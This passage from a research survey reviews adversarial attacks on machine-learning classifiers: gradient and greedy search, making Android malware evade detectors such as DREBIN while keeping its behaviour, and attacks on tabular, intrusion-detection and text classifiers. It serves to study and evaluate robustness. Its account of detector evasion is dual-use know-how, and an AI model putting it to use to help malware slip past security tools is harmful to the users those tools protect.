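3. It runs the classifier on each shortlisted change and keeps the one that most increases the score of the wrong label.

OMPGS repeats these steps for every subset of the changes made so far, so it can drop an earlier change that no longer helps. Each new change doubles the number of subsets.

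Wang and colleagues also extend the guarantee to classifiers that are not quite submodular. The extended guarantee depends on γ, the lowest ratio, across sets of changes, of the sum of their separate gains to their joint gain. If two changes gain 0.1 each alone but 0.4 together, γ is at most 0.5. Full greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best result, or 39% for γ = 0.5. γ tends to be higher for smoother classifiers.

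In the 2020 tests on IPS, full greedy search could fool an ordinary recurrent network by changing one event per record. OMPGS changed 2.12 events on average with a shortlist of two and 1.52 with a shortlist of ten, succeeding on 98% of records. When it picked randomly from the shortlist of ten instead of testing each change, it needed 3.37 changes. The gradient therefore helped find candidates but was unreliable for choosing between them, as GRS later showed for pixels.

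Restricting a network to positive weights makes the objective submodular, and OMPGS needed only 1.01 changes against such a network. But the network's accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary network, so developers have little reason to use the kind of classifier on which greedy search works best.

### What each search can miss

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) compared these methods with FEAT, which also shortlists features by gradient. From the shortlist, FEAT favors features that have raised the wrong label's score so far, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. This avoids testing every subset of earlier changes.

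The table shows success rates, classifier runs and running times per record. The attacks could change five events in IPS and 14 features in reports on Windows programs.

| Attack | Use of the gradient | IPS | Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | none | 80%, 37,000 runs, 136 s | 88%, 213,256 runs, 435 s |
| FEAT with random shortlists | none | 74%, 2,500 runs, 20 s | 87%, 9,959 runs, 4 s |
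| OMPGS | shortlist | 77%, 127 runs, 2 s | 80%, 27,758 runs, 360 s |
| FEAT | shortlist | 92%, 111 runs, 0.3 s | 91%, 5,923 runs, 3 s |

The run counts leave out the computation of gradients, and some of the counts are doubtful. By the paper's own formula, FEAT needs at least 1,103 runs per round on IPS, ten times the reported total. The running times still show a large reduction. The gradient's effect on the success rate is clearest from a comparison of the two versions of FEAT, where it added 18 percentage points on IPS but only 4 on Windows programs.

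Lei and colleagues found a similar advantage on text in 2019. Their gradient-guided search picks the five words with the largest gradients and tries combinations of replacements. On news stories, it fooled a convolutional network 45.4% of the time, against 28.4% for greedy search without gradients and 12.8% for an attack that used only the gradient. But during the tests the network still used 5% dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. This put the greedy search at a disadvantage, because it changes one word at a time and the noise from dropout can hide the effect of a single word.

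A gradient shortlist can leave out a feature if the loss is flat at the feature's current value but changes sharply further along the step. Full greedy search would find that feature because it tests the complete change. Both methods can miss two changes that work only together. If each change alone lowers the wrong label's score by 1 but the pair raises it by 3, neither looks worth making first. Testing all pairs would find this one, but an IPS record has about 231 million pairs of replacements.

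## From an altered feature vector to a working program

A gradient attack on a malware detector produces a feature vector that the detector labels harmless, but the attacker needs a program that has those features and does the same damage as the original. Even if such a program exists, the vector does not show how to write it.

### Why the gradient stops at the feature vector

DREBIN, an Android malware detector from 2014, searches an app's files for items such as permissions, web addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. It records a 1 for each item it finds and a 0 for each item it doesn't, and a linear classifier adds up the weights of the items found. The training set in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) contained 1,461,078 different items.

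Many apps can share one vector, because DREBIN ignores how the code uses an item. Other vectors match no usable app. Even an app that Pierazzi and colleagues built to do almost nothing had three features, because an app that a user can open needs a main screen. The mapping from programs to vectors therefore has no inverse. Researchers call the search for a program that fits a given vector the inverse feature-mapping problem.

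Image networks also compute internal features that have no inverse, but they use differentiable functions, so the gradient propagates back to the pixels. A search through an app's files has no gradient, so an attacker learns which features to change but not which edits to the app would change them.

### Side-effect features

A real edit usually changes more features than the attacker wants. A copied function call needs valid parameters, and the code that supplies them may add features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unwanted changes side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the edited program has the vector

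x + δ + η

Suppose a detector flags every app that scores above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.0. Feature A has a weight of −1.2, so adding it should lower the score to −0.2. But the code that provides A also adds two features with weights of +0.3 and +0.1, so the actual score is 0.2 and the app is still flagged. Feature B has a weight of −0.9, and its code also adds a feature with a weight of −0.3. Adding B therefore lowers the score to −0.2 and evades the detector, although A ranks first by gradient.

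Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to the projection step in PGD, but an attacker can rarely compute this "projection" in advance, because the same piece of code can have different side effects in different programs. If a vector has only just crossed the boundary, side effects can push it back across or further past it. If the attacker has found the vector with the best possible score, no real program can score better, because its vector was already among the candidates.

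### Four conditions for a real adversarial program

The framework that Pierazzi and colleagues proposed in 2019 requires anyone who designs such an attack to specify four things:

- **Available transformations** are the edits that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the program still behaves as before. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so the framework defines it through a set of tests on which both programs must agree.
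- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the program would take it for a genuine one.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack survives automatic cleaning that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

A small L-p norm does not guarantee that the altered program behaves as before or looks plausible. Changing one instruction can break a program, while adding a thousand may not affect what it does.

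Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real adversarial program can exist only if at least one vector that obeys the feature-space rules fools the detector. Every permitted program has a feature vector that obeys these rules, so if no such vector fools the detector, no permitted program does.

This reasoning fails if the rules exclude vectors that real programs can have. For example, an L0 budget of 20 features is too small when a real edit can change 200. A failed gradient attack is also only weak evidence that no adversarial vector exists.

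Their sufficient condition also requires that the attacker know how to produce every permitted change to the vector exactly. This holds for pixels but rarely for programs. An attacker needs less than this, since one working program is enough. If the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

### Searching by gradient or by trial

A gradient-driven search uses the gradient to decide which features to change and an approximate inverse mapping to choose the edits. It can allow for side effects by scoring whole edits instead of single features, which would rank B ahead of A in the example above. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) adds up the gradients of linked features and uses the total to decide whether to change them together. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) builds a matrix that matches features with the edits that change them,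 so that gradient descent can select edits directly.

A problem-driven search edits the program, checks the detector's response and builds on the edits that helped. It measures side effects instead of predicting them, but it has to produce a real object for every trial. Xu, Qi and Evans attacked PDF malware detectors this way in 2016 with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines candidates. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, Xu's team opened the altered files in an isolated environment to check that the malicious network activity persisted.

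### Early attacks on feature vectors and raw bytes

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues used the gradient of a neural network's output to choose up to 20 features to add to an Android app. They added only entries in the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, so the app's behavior stayed the same. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could detect and remove these additions, for example by looking for permissions that the code never uses.

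Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) also only add features in their attacks, which include Bit Gradient Ascent and repeated FGSM with rounding. They assume that additions are harmless to the program, which covers the first condition and part of the second.

In 2023, Li and colleagues re-ran both sets of attacks on two collections of Android malware, without limiting the number of added features. An undefended neural network that had detected 96% of the malware in one collection and 98% in the other detected none under the attack by Grosse and colleagues or any of three attacks by Al-Dujaili and colleagues. An attack that imitated harmless apps without using gradients left detection at 10% and 7%, even when it could try imitating 30 different apps.

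Li and colleagues measured these rates on feature vectors without building the corresponding apps, so the 100% success rate does not measure how many of those apps would have worked.

Detectors that read a program's raw bytes are more like image classifiers, because their input is the file itself. In 2018, Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked MalConv, a neural network of this kind, by choosing bytes to add at the end of Windows programs. The attacker controls these bytes exactly, and adding them has no side effects. The program behaves as before because its existing code is unchanged.

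The bytes are discrete, so the attack has to convert each gradient direction into one of the available byte values. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the attack meets only two of the four conditions, because a defender could strip the redundant bytes and the attack's design does not address plausibility.

### The experiment on 170,000 Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to meet all four conditions. It copies pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, behind a check that always fails, so the copied code never runs. The check is hard for automatic analysis to resolve, which is meant to keep cleaning tools from removing the code. The attack first estimates each piece's side effects by inserting it into the nearly empty app. It then ranks the pieces by their total effect on the malicious app's score and adds them until the detector is expected to label the app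 harmless.

The 2019 experiment used 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, and held back a random 34% for testing. It targeted DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and missed 10%, while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 and missed 31%.

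Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only the apps that each detector, DREBIN or Sec-SVM, had caught. They report a 100% success rate against both, excluding apps on which the code-editing tool crashed. If crashes count as failures, the success rate was 89.5% against DREBIN and 80.4% against Sec-SVM, or 85.0% and 73.3% when the attack aimed for a score well inside the harmless range.

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype. Excluding the crashes is therefore reasonable when asking whether evasion is possible, but an estimate of what an attacker would have achieved with this tool should include them.

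Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, but the resulting apps had similar overall statistics, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring an attacker's effort with L-p norms overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM gives.

They installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a simulated phone, as a basic check that the apps were not broken. For the malicious behavior, they relied on the argument that code that never runs cannot change it.

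### What happened when the apps ran on a phone

In 2026, Scano and colleagues tested that argument on a phone running Android 11. They operated each app automatically for four minutes before and after the attack, then compared the error logs and the calls to security-relevant system functions.

The code released by Pierazzi and colleagues produced only 4 altered apps from 100 against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues found two faults in it and fixed them one at a time. They also tested their own attack, DroidBreaker, and a 2020 attack called ADE, for which they used altered apps that its developers had published.

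| Attack | Installed | Ran without errors | Made the same system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

With both repairs, the 2019 attack evaded the detectors every time, but only 32 of the apps (64%) kept their behavior. (The article's text gives 38 apps, which would be 76%.) Scano and colleagues suggest that the cause is the checks in front of the copied code, not the copied code itself. The checks do run, and they can affect which system calls the app makes afterward.

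Installation was a poor test of whether an app worked, since every attack in the table passed it. In the stricter test, a result of 64% on 50 apps is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 76%, and four minutes may be too short for malware that waits before acting. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures also had nothing to do with the attack, because those apps broke even when Scano and colleagues unpacked and rebuilt them without changes.

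The same experiment measured side effects. An attack on vectors alone needed to change an average of 1.0 feature to evade DREBIN and 6.2 to evade Sec-SVM. The repaired 2019 attack was expected to change 5.0 and 13.3 features, but its editing tool added further code, so the finished apps differed in 20.7 and 26.6. Measured by the number of changed features, Sec-SVM is about six times as hard to evade as DREBIN in the vector-only attack, but only 1.3 times as hard in the finished apps.

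Scano and colleagues also tested a version of DroidBreaker that uses no gradients and can query the detector up to 40 times. The table compares it with AdvDroidZero, an earlier black-box attack, and gives the range of results across detectors. Each adjusted rate is the success rate multiplied by the average share of apps that kept their behavior, which was 92% for DroidBreaker and 56% for AdvDroidZero.

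| Attack | Test apps | Success rate | Adjusted for working apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 2018 | 94–100% | 86–92% |
| DroidBreaker | 2020–2022 | 85–96% | 78–88% |
| AdvDroidZero | 2018 | 70–93% | 40–53% |
| AdvDroidZero | 2020–2022 | 30–33% | 17–19% |

DroidBreaker reduced the average detection rate of 70 commercial scanners from 27% to 13%. Just giving the apps a new digital signature reduced it to 22%, so more than a third of the drop required no adversarial change.

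### When side effects matter little

By contrast, Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that side effects did not notably weaken their attacks in preliminary experiments, though they gave no figures. Their detector used 10,000 common features and left out several kinds that are easy to alter, such as the names of an app's screens and services. Their edits also mostly added or hid individual items rather than copying whole pieces of code.

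The second difference probably matters more. DroidBreaker also makes small edits, and it evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM with as few feature changes as the attack that changes only the feature vector. Large side effects seem to come mainly from copying large pieces of code, and less from the detector's choice of features. Side effects can also hurt the attacker. Li and colleagues point out that hiding one system call can introduce others that their detector counts.

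An edit with small side effects can still break the program. Li and colleagues altered apps with three attacks and tested 100 randomly chosen apps from each of two collections, using a tool that operates apps at random. Before any attack, 80 apps in the first collection and 76 in the second passed. After the attacks, 65 to 68 passed in the first and 58 to 65 in the second, depending on the attack. If the apps that passed afterwards had also passed before, the attacks broke between 14% and 24% of the working apps. Counting every failure among the altered apps would make the damage look about twice as large, because many apps failed before they were altered.

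### Defenses tested on altered apps

Most of these attacks only add features. A monotonic classifier, whose score can only rise when a program gains features, would stop them. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a 2018 test on Windows malware in which such classifiers had many false alarms and an average detection rate 13% lower. They also suggest evading this defense by starting from a harmless program and adding as little malicious code as possible.

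More recent evaluations include real apps from the start. *DMLDroid* (2025) presents a detector that combines several kinds of app data, and tests it on apps with altered permissions and declared message types. It runs each altered app in an emulator and compares the logs with those of the original app.

A competition at a 2025 security conference measured the two kinds of robustness separately. In one track, the attacker changed up to 100 entries in DREBIN's feature vector. For binary features, the L0 and L1 norms are the same. In another track, the attacker edited the apps themselves, using changes meant to preserve their function. Detectors could enter only if they flagged at most 1% of harmless apps.

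DeepTrust, by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, won with a sequence of neural networks trained partly on adversarial examples. Each app passes through the networks in turn until one meets a condition for deciding, so an attacker cannot easily tell which network to fool. DeepTrust beat the next-best entry by up to 266% on altered vectors and up to 217% on altered apps. These margins are relative, so an increase in detection from 5% to 18% would count about the same as one from 20% to 73%. In the vector track, the attacker could see the detector's scores but not its weights, so the result does not measure resistance to a white-box gradient attack.

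## Results on tabular data and network records

The Android studies rebuilt the altered apps and ran them, but researchers who attack classifiers of tabular data usually only change a record's feature vector and check the result against a list of rules. In the studies below, nobody sent the altered traffic or submitted the altered loan applications. The success rates therefore show how often an attack found a record that fools the classifier and breaks none of the listed rules.

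### Two studies of network rules

In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues ran their adaptive version of JSMA on two sets of network records, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. The attack altered malicious records to make them pass as benign, without pairing a protocol with features that never occur under it. Its success rates were above 95%. Against one model trained on NSL-KDD, it changed only about 4 of the 123 columns on average.

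This success is partly due to weak classifiers. The networks labeled only 77% and 75% of the test records correctly, which was typical for these datasets at the time. Before the attack, the NSL-KDD network in this example labeled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records (39%) as benign, and the attack skipped those. In the rest, it very often switched the service to IRC, a chat system, and raised the number of accessed files, because records with these values were mostly benign.

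Sheatsley and colleagues then combined the most frequent changes into one fixed list and applied it to other test records. Changing the same three features was sometimes enough to make a network misclassify more than 80% of those records.

A real attacker cannot control every feature, so another test limited the attack to a random subset. On NSL-KDD, this test used 317 records that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. Success began to fall when the attack could change only about 12 of the 41 original features, and it was slightly below 50% with five. But the features that a real attacker controls are not a random sample. An attacker might set the size of each packet but have no influence over the server's replies, so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

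In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team, concluded that rules do protect classifiers. They reduced NSL-KDD to 11 features and a phishing website dataset to 10, then learned 5,330 and 1,995 rules from them, respectively. After more than ten steps of PGD, between 60% and 82% of the altered records broke a rule. Rules learned from the training data alone rejected about 1.7% of new, unaltered network records and 0.45% of new, unaltered phishing records.

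The team then used a solver to repair the altered records, which restored up to 34% of the classifier's accuracy on the phishing data. Some of that gain arose because the team counted records that the solver failed to repair as correctly classified. The solver could change at most 20% of the features, and about 40% of the phishing records stayed invalid.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
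| Data | NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, with 41 and 48 features | NSL-KDD and phishing websites, with 11 and 10 features |
| Main attack | changes a few features and repairs the record each time | PGD changes many features, then a solver repairs the record |
| Rules | which features can occur with which protocol | thousands of rules linking all the features |
| Measure | share of attacked records that pass as benign | accuracy, with invalid records counted as correct |

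The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. The 2021 team also tested a saliency attack that, like the one from 2020, changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, and the solver could repair almost all of these. With PGD, nearly 60% broke a rule. The rules therefore mainly hindered an attack that changes many features at once. The classifiers in the 2021 study may also have been harder to fool because there were fewer features and the rules were stricter.

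### Gradient and search attacks on four datasets

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues compared gradient and search attacks under the same conditions. Their four datasets describe phishing web addresses, loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients. They attacked five neural networks designed for tabular data on each dataset, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and counted every invalid output as a failed attack.

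CPGD is the team's earlier gradient attack, and CAPGD is the later one. MOEVA is a search-based attack that evolves altered records over 100 generations of 100 new candidates each. It favors candidates that come closer to fooling the network, stay near the original and break fewer rules. The team's combined attack, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs CAPGD and then MOEVA.

The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, before and after the attacks. The figures cover only the class that matters most in each dataset: phishing addresses, loans that borrowers failed to repay, botnet traffic and patients who died.

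| Data | Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| | RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| | VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| | TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Credit | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
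| | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| | RLN | 97.8 | unchanged | unchanged | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| | VIME | 95.1 | unchanged | unchanged | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| | STG | 95.3 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
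| | TabNet | 96.1 | unchanged | unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| | RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| | VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| | STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

The older gradient attacks had little effect, and testing with them alone would have made all 20 networks look robust. CPGD lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percentage points, and LowProFool by at most 0.3. CAPGD succeeded on every record where either of these had, and on 6,597 more.

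No single improvement explains this difference. On the credit network whose accuracy fell from 68.3% to 0.2%, removing any one of CAPGD's four main components still left accuracy at 5.3% or less. Different components mattered on different datasets. Repairing equations at every step helped only on the credit data, where TabNet's accuracy was 30.4% without the repair and 6.3% with it. On the intensive-care data, TabNet's accuracy was 42.3% without the adaptive step size and 10.2% with it.

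Outside the botnet data, CAPGD beat MOEVA on 10 of the 15 networks. It took 1 to 8 seconds per test, while MOEVA took 48 to 165. Across all four datasets, CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 records and MOEVA alone on 953, so combining them, as CAA does, lowered accuracy further on most networks. An older search, BF\*, was usually much weaker and took up to 10,472 seconds (almost three hours). On the credit data, it did slightly better than CAA against one network, STG, reducing its accuracy to 53.0%.

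### Why the gradient failed on botnet traffic

CAPGD had no effect on any of the five botnet classifiers, although valid adversarial examples existed for at least some of them. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0%, and CAA did the same with half the budget.

Simonetto and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this dataset to its 360 relations between features. Preliminary tests in the 2021 study by Sheatsley and colleagues may explain why. In those tests, enforcing every rule at every step sometimes confined an attack to small, isolated regions of valid records around the original. A gradient attack that moves many features at once may leave such a region immediately and never reach another.

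The comparison did not include FENCE, the gradient attack by Chernikova and Oprea, who also prepared this version of the botnet data. FENCE updates related features together, so it might avoid the problem. The team therefore showed failure only for the three gradient attacks it ran, and other gradient attacks could do better.

MOEVA's results depended on how long the search ran. RLN's accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, below 40% after 200 and zero after 1,000, so a short search would have overstated its robustness. VIME's accuracy also fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longest search, though adversarial examples may still exist for them.

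### How large a change the budget allowed

An L2 budget of 0.5 allows large changes to numeric features. If every feature is scaled between 0 and 1, an attacker can move one feature by half its range, or 25 features by a tenth of their range each. Simonetto and colleagues chose the L2 norm because it is the most established, and noted that nobody had compared the alternatives with human judgments.

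The same budget may be too small to change any categorical feature. The team one-hot encoded the categories in the credit data and described the L2 norm as suitable for both numbers and categories, but did not explain how they measured a switch between categories. Under the usual formula, a switch has an L2 size of 1.41, nearly three times the budget. If the team used that formula, the credit results measure only the effect of changing other features. An attacker who could also misreport a category, such as the purpose of a loan, might do better.

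With a budget of 0.25, CAA still reduced RLN's accuracy to 0% on the credit data. On the phishing data, TabTransformer kept 31.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% at the standard budget. The attack therefore did not need large changes in every case.

Raising the budget sometimes made CAA less effective. On the credit data, STG kept 38.5% accuracy at a budget of 1 but 48.9% at a budget of 5. Every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. One likely cause is that CAPGD's first step is twice the budget and the attack has only ten steps to converge.

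### Malware and a wider benchmark

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to test more than 200 networks. They added a fifth dataset, which describes Windows programs by 24,222 features. Five networks with ordinary training detected 93% to 99% of the malware before the attack and 93% to 97% after it.

The attack may have been too weak to support the team's claim that these malware detectors are completely robust. MOEVA's standard settings produce about 10,000 candidates for each program, fewer than one per feature. On the botnet data, a longer search overturned an equally strong finding of robustness. The team left malware out of its later experiments, so it is unclear whether a longer search would overturn this result too. Attacks that edit Android apps directly have evaded other malware detectors almost every time.

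The benchmark also compared attacks that obey the rules with attacks that ignore them. For networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between robustness to one kind of attack and robustness to the other. A developer who used an attack that ignores the rules to choose the safest network could therefore easily pick the wrong one. Accuracy was no better a guide, since adding synthetic records to the phishing and botnet training sets changed accuracy little but made some networks more robust and others less so.

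These robustness figures cover only malicious records, so a classifier that labels everything malicious keeps a perfect score however the records are changed. One neural network for botnet detection in the benchmark did this after training with synthetic records. It detected 100% of the botnet traffic but labeled only 0.7% of all records correctly. The team excluded such cases from its main comparisons, but anyone who reuses the measure also has to check for false alarms.

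False alarms are also common in the credit networks. RLN flagged about 68% of the loans that defaulted, but only 32% of the loans it flagged defaulted. A network that separates good and bad loans this poorly may score many of them close to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the decision.

The benchmark lists STG's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data as 50.3%, but the earlier study reported 63.8%. This looks like a copying error, because 50.3% is VIME's figure.

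### Tabular foundation models

Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on a large collection of synthetic tables. To classify a new record, the model takes labeled examples from the user's dataset as context, without updating its weights. An attacker with full access to the model and the context can still compute a gradient with respect to the new record.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL with the same L2 budget of 0.5. The models received up to 10,000 records as context. The botnet and malware datasets have too many features for these models, so the tests covered the other three datasets. The table again gives accuracy in percent on the class of interest.

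| Data | Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

Both models were vulnerable, though not unusually so. On all three datasets, STG was much more robust, with 52.6% to 63.6% accuracy under CAA, while TabNet did worse.

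Ranking the models by the gradient attack alone would have been misleading. On the phishing data, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD, the highest of the seven models that the team could attack with gradients. Adding the search reduced its accuracy to 20.2% and moved it to fourth. Even 20.2% may overstate its robustness, because the accuracy of both foundation models on the phishing data more than halved when the team extended the search from 50 generations to 200. Doubling the number of gradient steps made little difference.

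Changing the amount of context had little effect in most tests. The exception was TabPFNv2 on the credit data, where a larger context made the model much less robust. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the context, a small sample drawn from more than a million loans, may cause overfitting.

### Tree ensembles

Many tabular classifiers are ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record. Suppose one tree adds 0.1 to an applicant's score if the income feature is above 0.32. Changing that feature from 0.30 to 0.29 or 0.31 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. At 0.32 the score jumps, so the gradient is undefined. An ensemble adds up many such steps, and its score is also flat between them.

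The attacker can instead compute adversarial examples on a neural network and try them on the trees. In their 2020 work on NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and colleagues tested their fixed list of changes on four other kinds of classifier, including decision trees. For most of these, more than 80% of the records that fooled the neural network also fooled the other classifier.

In 2025, Djilani and colleagues compared this approach with direct attacks. They used MOEVA, which needs only the classifier's output, for the direct attacks. For the transfer attacks, they ran CAA on a neural network trained for the same task. The table gives the trees' accuracy in percent, with one of the more successful source networks in each case.

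| Data | Target | No attack | Direct search | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 (from VIME) |
| | XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 (from VIME) |
| Phishing | Random forest | 95.9 | 48.3 | 76.3 (from RLN) |
| | XGBoost | 97.4 | 16.3 | 46.6 (from TabTransformer) |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 49.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 (from TabNet) |
| | XGBoost | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56.7 (from TabICL) |

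On the credit data, the transfer attack fooled the random forest far more often than the direct search did. The gradient attack, CAPGD, produced most of the adversarial examples for VIME, since it reduced VIME's accuracy to 3.6% and the search then lowered it only to 2.8%. Gradients can therefore help an attacker against a classifier that has no gradient of its own, such as a random forest.

The choice of source network makes a large difference. Adversarial examples from VIME left the random forest with 6.5% accuracy on the credit data, while those from STG left it with 55.4%. An attacker who cannot test examples on the target cannot be sure which source will work. The source networks were also trained on the same dataset as the trees, an advantage that many real attackers lack.

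### Query attacks on a network detector

An attacker can also query the trees directly. Silva and colleagues tested this with AURORA, their tool for measuring the robustness of tabular classifiers. They attacked the intrusion detector described earlier, a CatBoost tree ensemble with 99.74% accuracy that uses only four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state.

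The table shows how often each attack changed the detector's answer on 1,000 records. A2PM was designed for tabular data. The other three attacks come from work on images and include the final step that restores valid values.

| Attack | Answers changed | Typical distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 2.05 | 0.17 s |
| HopSkipJump | 42.9% | 4.0 | 196 s |
| Boundary Attack | 9.4% | 2.0 | 422 s |
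| Zeroth Order Optimization | 0% | 0 | 2 s |

Zeroth Order Optimization estimates a gradient by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. Its complete failure against a tree ensemble is expected, because tiny input changes usually leave the ensemble's output the same. The other attacks do not depend on such an estimate, so they can cross the regions where the output is constant.

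A2PM was over a thousand times faster than HopSkipJump and changed twice as many answers. It also made malicious records pass as benign in 84.5% of attempts. The final step put the image attacks at a disadvantage, because it ran only after the search had finished and could undo a successful change. Silva and colleagues plan to enforce validity at every step instead.

The 89.2% figure depends on a loose definition of a realistic change. AURORA counts each category switch as a distance of 2 and starts to discount a record only when its total distance exceeds about 4. An attack can therefore change both the protocol and the connection state without penalty. AURORA checks that each category has exactly one value, but not whether a protocol and a connection state can occur together. Even if they can, the attacker would have to carry out the same attack over the new protocol, which may be impossible.

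## Results on text classifiers

Each word in a text is a categorical variable with tens of thousands of possible values, whereas only some columns in a loan record are categorical. No list of rules can determine whether an altered sentence still means the same thing. An attack on a text classifier therefore needs a substitute for the L-p norm and a way to check that the altered text keeps its true label.

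### What takes the place of a norm

Researchers usually combine several measures:

| Measure | What it captures | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit count | how many words or characters differ | adding "not" is a single edit |
| Word-vector similarity | how alike the old and new words are | opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" often have similar vectors |
| Sentence similarity | how alike the two whole texts are | one decisive word in a long text |
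| Perplexity | how poorly a language model predicts the text | a fluent sentence with a new meaning |

The similarity measures usually take the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A text has a perplexity of 50 if a language model gives each word a probability of 1/50, and lower values indicate more fluent text.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, illustrate the last row with an altered line from Shakespeare. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is as grammatical as the original but means something else. They also point out that the right measure depends on the attacker's purpose. For example, people who download a pirated document may not care that it looks altered, as long as they can read it.

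### Why a small step may reach no word

An attacker can use the gradient to change a word's vector (its embedding), but most vectors don't correspond to any word. Suppose "good" has the vector (0.40, 0.30) and its nearest neighbor, "decent", has (0.55, 0.10), a distance of 0.25. If the attacker moves "good" by less than 0.125 in any direction, the nearest word is still "good", and converting the result back to text undoes the attack. A larger step may reach another word, but that word may not have a similar meaning.

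A 2016 attack replaced a word with the one whose difference from it best matched the signs of the gradient. The attack ignores how far the new word is from the original, and in 2018 Yang and colleagues judged its success rate to be low.

### GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which searches for probabilities instead of words. It uses a table with one row for each token (a word or part of a word) in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities.

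Every entry starts at 0, except that the original token's entry starts at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. The attack then adjusts the table for 100 steps. At each step, it makes ten Gumbel-softmax draws, which produce mixtures of tokens, and feeds the classifier the matching mixtures of token vectors. It follows the gradient to reduce

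margin + λ₁ × (improbability of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity)

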